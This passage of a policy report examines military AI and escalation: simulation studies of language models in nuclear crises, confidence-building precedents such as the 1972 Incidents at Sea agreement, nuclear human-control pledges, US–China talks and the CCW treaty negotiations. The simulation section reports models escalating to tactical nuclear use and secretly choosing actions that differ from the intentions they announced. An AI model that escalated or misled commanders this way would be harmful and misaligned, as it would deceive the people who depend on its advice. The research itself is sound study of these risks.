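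Better information might calm a crisis too. Software that searches thousands of satellite images could establish within hours that a rival's tanks have returned to barracks, while a small team of analysts might need a week. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. But the same capability can also escalate a crisis, because the country with 40 missiles in its forests would worry that a rival able to find tanks could find its missiles.

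### Language models in simulated crises

Commanders can now get advice from language models, which may have tendencies of their own in a crisis. Later tests for such tendencies have followed the approach of two studies from 2024, although developers have long since replaced the models those studies used.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Each action had a severity score, from −2 for easing tension to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers tested five models ten times in each of three scenarios and found no significant de-escalation by any model in any scenario. In the "neutral" scenario, which had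 no initial attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and it took a nuclear action about once per run, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. They gave some of the nations conflicting aims, so even the neutral scenario contained reasons to fight.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts. The experts, in 21 teams, responded to a crisis near the Taiwan Strait in which an American AI weapon kills members of China's maritime militia, and the models simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on eight. Both models were more likely than the experts to escalate before the weapon killed anyone, and GPT-3.5 was also more likely to let it fire automatically.

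GPT-3.5 also reacted oddly to orders. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing (American lives first, avoiding escalation third), the model fired on Chinese vessels more often. Describing the simulated players as "strict pacifists" rather than "aggressive sociopaths" made no measurable difference.

The human experts' choices did not clearly depend on whether the briefing described the AI weapon as accurate, which counts somewhat against the claim that reliability changes how commanders behave. The results did show a tendency toward such an effect, but 21 teams may have been too few to confirm it.

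Payne's simulation used newer models and gave them longer to play. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This figure is a share of games, not of decisions, though AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

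| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule made its chosen action more severe. In one of those games, it had ordered tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets". Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

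The rules may explain much of this. In Payne's game, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and enough territory won the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, removed that kind of pressure and let models set their own goals in a border dispute between nuclear powers. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The analysts ran each version just a few times. They also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

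Other explanations for the escalation are possible. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training data, because public writing on nuclear strategy has much more about threats and resolve than about how to tolerate defeat. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that multi-turn games produce patterns too complex for researchers to isolate what drives a choice. Some simulations also ended differently from Payne's. In those described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

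*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put single questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The Chinese model GLM had the highest rate, but nearly all of its nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times with the options shuffled, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of prompts.

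The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model escalates. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to reason in Japanese about an English prompt also reduced launches sharply. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game is too artificial to predict what any of the models would advise in a war, but a military that tests a model only in English could miss how it behaves in another language its officers use.

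### From a model's answer to a commander's decision

A simulation shows how a model responds to a particular prompt, but not what a command staff would do with the model's advice. Panda and Reddie point out that games between models provide data about models, whereas people still make the decisions in a nuclear crisis. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use. A command staff can also wait, ask for better intelligence or call the other side. Jensen and colleagues offered five options on escalation, but none of these actions was a separate choice.

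A model can influence a decision without making it. If a staff officer asks a model for five options and four of them use force, the commander starts from that list. US Central Command used Claude through the Maven system during the war on Iran, so such influence is possible in real operations, but no public evidence shows that a model recommended escalation in that war.

Inconsistent advice might do less harm than it seems to, because two officers who get different answers have a reason to stop and think. A consistent bias is harder to notice. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives the same wrong weight however many times the meat is weighed. If staffs across an alliance used the same model, they could all receive the same bad advice and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

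Experiments with people would show more about how AI advice affects decisions in a crisis. Researchers could adapt Lin-Greenberg's method by giving many staffs the same crisis, letting half of them consult a model, and comparing how many in each group decide to strike. Neither Payne nor Lamparth and colleagues tested advice in this way. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) did involve people, but it tested how well a model imitates Russia, not how it affects decisions as an adviser to NATO. NATO defence attachés played through about 24 hours of an Arctic crisis against the model, then joined outside specialists on Russia in assessing how plausibly it had behaved.

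### What military documents say about escalation

Armed forces have linked the reliability of their machines to escalation, but usually in a few words and without evidence. In the clearest American example, the Defense Innovation Board proposed in 2019 that people or software should be able to switch off systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon adopted the principle in 2020 but removed the word "escalatory", leaving "unintended behavior". Its Directive 3000.09 is meant to minimise failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". Such an engagement could obviously start a fight, but the phrase does not mention escalation.

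NATO's principle of governability also refers to systems that show "unintended behaviour", and Britain's principle of reliability calls for systems that are "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Neither principle mentions escalation. NSM-25, the American memorandum that President Trump revoked in June, warned that people who rely too much on a system may exercise worse judgement. That warning explains how misplaced trust could cause an accident, but it doesn't cover how a rival would respond.

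China openly links military AI to escalation, but attributes the risk to the pursuit of military advantage rather than to unreliable systems. Its 2021 position paper urges states, especially the major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and warns of strategic miscalculation, damaged trust and escalating conflict. By that reasoning, a reliable American weapon could be more dangerous than an unreliable one, because it would add more to the United States' advantage. The argument serves China's interest in slowing its main competitor, and the paper offers no more evidence for it than Western governments offer for their own arguments.

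The Western argument is reasonable for accidents but weaker for the other routes to escalation. An operator who knows when a drone boat misidentifies fishing vessels is less likely to let it attack one. But a navy that trusts its boats may let more of them fire without human approval, and software that reliably finds missile launchers gives the launchers' owner more to fear. RAND recommended in 2020 that planners evaluate how far each new system and operating concept could escalate a conflict. Senior American officials must check an autonomous weapon's failures, tests, operators and legality before they approve it, but these checks do not cover how a rival would interpret what the weapon does.

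## Trust-building measures between rival militaries

Rival governments can reduce the risk of misreading each other's drones by agreeing in advance how their forces will behave near each other and how they will explain a mistake. Such agreements are confidence-building measures. They do not limit weapons, so a country can usually accept them without giving up anything it wants to build. Michael Horowitz, later a Pentagon official, and Paul Scharre proposed a range of these measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. One of their main models is a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

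### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other. Ships bumped, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews made threatening moves that an anxious captain could have mistaken for an attack. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the resulting agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

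The Incidents at Sea Agreement regulates behaviour on and over the high seas. Ships must stay well clear of each other and not interfere with the other side's formations. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or drop objects near them. Each government gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and reports collisions through its naval attaché. Delegations meet every year to review how the rules are working. The agreement does not limit weapons or provide for inspectors or penalties.

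Both navies still had good reasons to comply. Their ships followed each other, so a captain who broke the rules could soon expect the same treatment, and breaches put each navy's own sailors at risk. Breaches were also easy to see. Smith adds in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the text as a practical matter, in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The yearly meetings continued through most of the crises of the 1980s.

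The agreement's effect is hard to measure because relations were already improving when it began. It also did not cover territorial waters. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Other governments still copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such an agreement.

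### Drones under rules written for crews

Much of this approach suits drones, because the rules concern what a ship does rather than how it works. A foreign captain cannot inspect a drone boat's software but can see whether it keeps its distance. Horowitz and Scharre consider this an important advantage over arms control, where hidden programming makes compliance hard to verify.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement does not fit drones, because it defines aircraft as manned and warships as having a crew under naval discipline. The agreement is still in force, but the American MQ-9 drone lost over the Black Sea in 2023 fell outside its definition of aircraft. It also sets no minimum distance and lets captains judge what "well clear" means. Software needs a set distance or some other rule it can compute, and a rival that works out the distance can keep sailing just outside it.

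Captains also have less incentive to show restraint around drone boats than around crewed ships. Ramming a drone boat endangers nobody on it, and Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that its owner will respond more mildly than it would to the loss of a crew. A new agreement would therefore have to protect drones explicitly.

Rules are not enough by themselves. China and the United States have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters since 2014, yet CNAS notes that incidents continued. One likely reason is that many of these encounters happen near China's coast, where Beijing objects to the American patrols themselves. A rule that makes the patrols safer also makes them easier to continue, so China has less to gain from it than the Soviet Navy had when the Soviet and American fleets were following each other.

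### A proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for air and sea. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave around other countries' forces. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult each other when questions arose, possibly over a hotline during an incident. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would probably need to write it down so everyone knew what to expect.

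One argument is that the best rules enforce themselves, because a state that breaks them harms its own interests. The ban on refusing to take prisoners is an example, since enemies who expect to be killed after surrendering will fight to the end. Similarly, a government could declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every navy adopted this "shoot-second posture", none would want to start a fight.

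This works only if the machines can tell when someone has fired at them. A boat that mistakes a warning shot for an attack could still start a fight. A safer version would make the boat withdraw after the first shot and let a person decide whether to return fire, though the navy would have to accept losing some boats.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or a radio signal that shows how much they do by themselves. Such marks are easy to fake, and many systems can switch between modes. In 2003 an American Patriot crew misjudged what its own system would do in auto-fire mode, so a foreign crew could easily misread a coloured light at sea. States could instead keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or airline routes. This would help most in disputed waters, but a government may fear that withdrawing its drones from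 them would look like giving up its claim.

Militaries may abandon even a sensible rule if following it becomes too dangerous. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare regulated how warships could stop and seize merchant ships. A submarine that surfaced to comply exposed itself to attack, and navies began sinking ships without warning. A rule that drones must broadcast their position would probably fail the same way once a war began. The proposed agreement is therefore more useful in peacetime and in a crisis, when both sides still want to avoid a fight.

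### What a malfunction notice is worth

Suppose a rival's drone attacks a patrol boat, and the victim's government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it was an accident. The rival then says over the hotline that the drone malfunctioned. The more often states send such notices after deliberate attacks, the less this one should change the government's estimate.

The figures here are invented. If notices follow 90 per cent of accidents and 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, then out of 100 attacks, 20 are accidents, which produce 18 notices, and 80 are deliberate, which produce 24. Of the 42 notices, 18 are honest, so a notice raises the chance of an accident to 43 per cent. In general, if *p* is the chance of an accident before the notice, *a* the share of accidents that a notice follows and *d* the share of deliberate attacks that one follows, the new chance is

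*ap* / (*ap* + *d*(1 − *p*)).

| What the victim learns | How often it follows an accident | How often it follows a deliberate attack | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 20% |
| The rival sends a notice | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| The rival sends no notice | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| The rival sends a notice, but attackers always send them as often | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| The rival hands over flight data that show a fault | 60% | 3% | 83% |

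If attackers send notices as often as innocent governments do, a notice should not change the victim's view of what happened. To be convincing, a signal has to be harder for an attacker to send than for a government that has had an accident. The government can limit its own operations, for example by grounding every drone of the same type for a week, which would disrupt an attacker's plans for a second strike. It can also share evidence the victim can check, such as flight data that match the victim's radar records. In the example, such data are far more persuasive than a notice, even though fewer innocent governments can supply them. A government can do so only if its forces kept good records.

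The notice is still useful because it can arrive within minutes, while experts may need days to examine flight data. A government that sees a 43 per cent chance of an accident might wait for better evidence. The same notice is less convincing when relations are bad. If the government had first put the chance of an accident at 5 per cent, the notice would raise it only to 14 per cent. Silence also becomes suspicious once both sides expect notices, which is unfair to a government whose officers are still trying to find out what happened.

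In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two militaries have a hotline, but India took two days to announce publicly that a technical malfunction was to blame. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. It asked for a joint inquiry, which India did not accept. India dismissed three officers that August. Pakistan could confirm from the wreckage that the missile carried no warhead, which was probably better evidence of an accident than India's announcement.

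### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

Rival states have come closest to a common commitment on AI when dealing with nuclear weapons. Their commitments differ in how much of nuclear decision-making they cover, from detecting an attack and choosing targets to ordering a launch.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | AI that helps with warning or targeting while people stay involved |
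| British AI policy, 2022 | Human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times | Any use of AI in nuclear systems that leaves this control intact |
| US, British and French joint paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | The same uses of AI as the American review |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, targeting, and advice to leaders |
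| US defence act, December 2024 | A policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a presidential order | A ban on any particular use, including in warning and targeting |
| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | A ban on AI in any decision to start a nuclear launch or detonation | Warning and targeting |

The word "informing" makes the three Western powers' 2022 pledge broader than the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi. Software that sent a missile warning directly to a president, without an officer assessing it, would arguably break the 2022 pledge but not the 2024 statement. Even the 2022 pledge would allow an officer to pass on a probability of attack that software had calculated and the officer could not check. None of the commitments in the table bars a country from using AI to find a rival's hidden missile launchers, which could frighten the rival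 more than an automated launch system would.

American legislators have also proposed limits on AI in nuclear targeting. A bipartisan 2023 bill would have denied federal money for using autonomous weapons to launch nuclear weapons or select their targets without meaningful human control. Liang reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June 2026 to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee left the ban out of its draft.

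Russia has not made a joint statement with the United States like Xi's. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, called on Russia and China to match the Western commitment, and China partly did so that November. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders, and a Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which covers more than the decision to launch. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

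Horowitz and Scharre point out that cheating on a launch pledge would do the other side little harm, because most states would sign only if they already planned to keep humans in control. For the same reason, states that sign give up little and reveal little about themselves. They also raise an objection to banning automatic retaliation. A leader who fears being killed in a first strike, and has no automated system to retaliate afterwards, may be quicker to launch on an ambiguous warning.

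### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides announced no agreement, and the Biden–Xi statement followed six months later.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of that summit and finds that they meant different things by "strategic stability". Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. How convincing an offer of talks is also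 depends on the motive the other side sees behind it. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators took the American interest in AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed a way in September for the United States and China to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Trump and Xi then agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Chinese summary does not define an AI incident, so it is unclear whether a stray drone would count, or only something like a cyberattack by an AI agent.

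The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the American side, wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead. China also asked for cooperation on AI safety, but as part of a broader settlement covering trade and Taiwan. Lonergan notes that the new arrangements have no enforcement or verification, so they are confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

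The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent gave two different accounts of what they had agreed about military AI. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could apply to every target a drone selects, while the second would allow a general to order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

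The Chinese account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the article does not mention military decisions or present this as an agreement. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place separately from the summit.

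The two militaries have meanwhile kept meeting. They discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how they had applied the 2014 memorandum on air and sea encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The Shanghai session is the closest current equivalent of the old American–Soviet review meetings. The published accounts of the November meetings do not mention AI or drones. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) summarises a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the memorandum on crisis communication. It is not clear whether the two sides have since signed it.

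These channels have been less dependable than the naval channel was during the Cold War. China suspended several military talks, including those on maritime safety, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, and resumed them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. During the suspension, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course, but the Americans did not believe this and shot it down. The American defence secretary then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

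Unofficial talks are less exposed to such disputes because participants do not commit their governments to anything, but this also limits what the talks can achieve. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a shared glossary. A glossary is useful because China has defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly. In 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese military publicly recommended confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

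### Whether published rules change a rival's behaviour

A government can also try to build confidence on its own by publishing the rules it applies to its weapons. Horowitz and Scharre argue that publishing principles such as the Pentagon's, if other governments find them credible, can show that a government takes the risks seriously and encourage others to do the same. A government that plainly violates its principles can discredit both itself and the norm it was promoting.

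Publishing the American principles seems to have influenced allies, at least on paper, since several of their own lists resemble the American one. The most promising case involving a rival is the nuclear pledge. The United States, Britain and France published their commitment in 2022, an American official asked China to match it, and Xi accepted a narrower version in 2024. This is consistent with American influence but does not prove it. China may never have intended to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, in which case the statement changed only its public position.

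The effect of Directive 3000.09 is harder to judge. The Pentagon's directive has been public since 2012, and Russia has since reportedly used the autonomous V2U munition. This doesn't show that the directive had no effect, because nobody outside Russia knows what its armed forces would have built otherwise. Good evidence of an effect would be a Chinese or Russian planning document that cited the directive as a reason to delay a weapon, or to treat an attack by an American drone as a possible accident, but governments rarely release such documents.

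A careful foreign reader might also find the directive more alarming than reassuring, because of the attacks and waivers it permits. It also does not specify how an American drone boat will behave when a Chinese frigate comes close, which is what the frigate's captain most needs to know. The Pentagon could declare that behaviour in advance, and the captain could then check whether the boats behaved as declared.

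Publishing more about how the Pentagon tests its systems would help the captain less directly, but it might encourage other armed forces to test theirs properly. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a rival that learns to test better will also have more effective weapons. Publishing is therefore worthwhile if the United States fears malfunctioning Chinese drones more than effective ones.

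## Declarations, treaty talks and verification

An agreement on how drone boats behave does not limit how many a navy can build. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons themselves at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but have adopted none. They have produced non-binding declarations much faster, but the great powers' support for these has faded.

### The US Political Declaration

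The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. It contains ten measures. Endorsing states should adopt principles for military AI, take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and reduce unintended bias. Personnel should exercise appropriate care and be trained to understand a system's limits and the risk of automation bias. States should also define each system's uses clearly, keep documentation that can be audited, test the system rigorously throughout its life, and build in safeguards such as a way to switch it off.

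The declaration covers all military AI, including the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But a system only has to be auditable by the state's own defence personnel, so a foreign government gains no right to see anything. The February version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear use, but the revised text dropped that measure.

Most of the 58 states that had endorsed the declaration by November 2024 were allies or partners of the United States. China, Russia and India had not endorsed it. The declaration could therefore help allies compare their practices, but it did little to help the governments most likely to misinterpret what an American drone was doing.

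Endorsing states met near Washington in March 2024 and set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, Canada and Portugal the one on accountability, and Austria the one on oversight. The groups were meant to share national practices and help states carry out the measures. They do not appear to have published a joint standard or any account of how well endorsing states comply.

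The current administration has not publicly withdrawn the declaration, but it has done little to promote it. A Congressional Research Service primer from 2026 still gives the endorsement count from November 2024. In June 2026, President Trump revoked NSM-25, which had instructed the State Department to promote shared norms. The declaration is probably now useful mainly to other governments, which can cite it to remind the United States of what it endorsed.

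### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are open to governments, companies and researchers. None of the texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 at the close | Yes | Yes |
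| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 on 10 September | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 on 5 February; more joined later | No | No |

The Hague text mostly recognised that military AI carries risks and invited states to develop their own policies. The Seoul text was more specific and included the broad Western wording on human control of nuclear weapons, which may be one reason China did not endorse it. In A Coruña, governments were asked to affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, keep clear chains of command, assess risks, test systems, and share information about national oversight where security allowed.

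About two thirds of the governments present endorsed the Seoul text at the summit. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 did, or about four in ten. The share fell partly because of the text's content. Yasmin Afina, the UNIDIR researcher, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Tension between Washington and its European allies also made some delegations hesitate, according to the same report.

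The United States' and China's reasons for staying out have to be inferred from their other policies. Hegseth had signed his AI strategy less than a month earlier, and a new list of international expectations about risk assessment and testing would have fit poorly with it. The United States had also begun voting against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. China had already declined the Seoul text and generally prefers to discuss such rules at the UN, where it has more influence over the wording than at a summit run by American allies.

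Each may also have been watching the other. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be safer with restrictions but none wants to accept restrictions that its adversaries ignore. The A Coruña principles could do little to solve this because they gave endorsing states no way to find out what their adversaries were doing.

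### How the Geneva talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only forum where the main military powers regularly discuss rules for autonomous weapons. It dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and the limits are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The most recent protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

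By convention, the parties decide by consensus, which requires that no state formally objects. A single state can therefore block a treaty, a mandate or even an agenda. This practice keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks, since none of them can be outvoted, but it also limits any text to what the most reluctant state will accept.

Most of the treaty talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let diplomats discuss what the rules might contain without deciding whether they would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the mandate a "carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament.

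In 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts worked through successive drafts known as the "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states had done so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In a briefing before the review conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among these states, slightly more than half of its members.

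### Prohibitions and regulations in the draft

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters, so the definition would cover the hypothetical American munition that searches for one model of rocket launcher.

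States have argued about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the states that wanted to keep it in September 2025. Others objected that lethality is an effect of a weapon and that the laws of war do not depend on it. The December draft kept the word but specified that systems used only to destroy objects or cause injury are still covered.

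The draft has two tiers. The upper tier prohibits the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits using a system if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The lower tier regulates everything else. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

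- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the system in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- restriction to military objects within a defined perimeter.

Most of the upper tier repeats existing law, since a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate is already illegal. The lower tier would add more in practice. For example, an army that restricted such weapons to military objects could not send a drone to look for soldiers on foot. But these newer rules are weaker, because the draft says only that states "should" follow them.

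The experts adopted a final version on 4 September 2026, after late changes. In a transcript the UN published as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the final version had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and its ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. Austria said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". France and the United States both said the group still had to work out how to review systems after modification. Weapons reviews face the same problem with retrained software.

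Diplomats also disagreed about whether the text kept the two-tier approach. Spain and France thought it did, while Cuba regretted that it was missing. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit and had mostly confirmed general principles.

The agreed elements still have some value. States now share a description of what an autonomous weapon is, which the American delegation said had "long eluded" them. They also agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But Turkey said in a statement recorded by the United Nations that it joined the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

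### The November 2026 mandate

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what to do with these elements. The fullest account of the outcome is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the final document and the working papers to compare the main proposals with the result.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
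|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states had submitted their plan in October. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the plan set a deadline but named no weapons to prohibit, and would have left that choice to the negotiators.

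The day before the conference opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers such as the European Union taking the floor. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it was then weakened. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol". During the night this was changed to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". A later version referred only to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions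 and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia had both weakened the text earlier. He supports a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. The final document does not name the states that objected. Jurist also attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.

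Under the adopted mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that specifies how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, then for ten more days in 2028.

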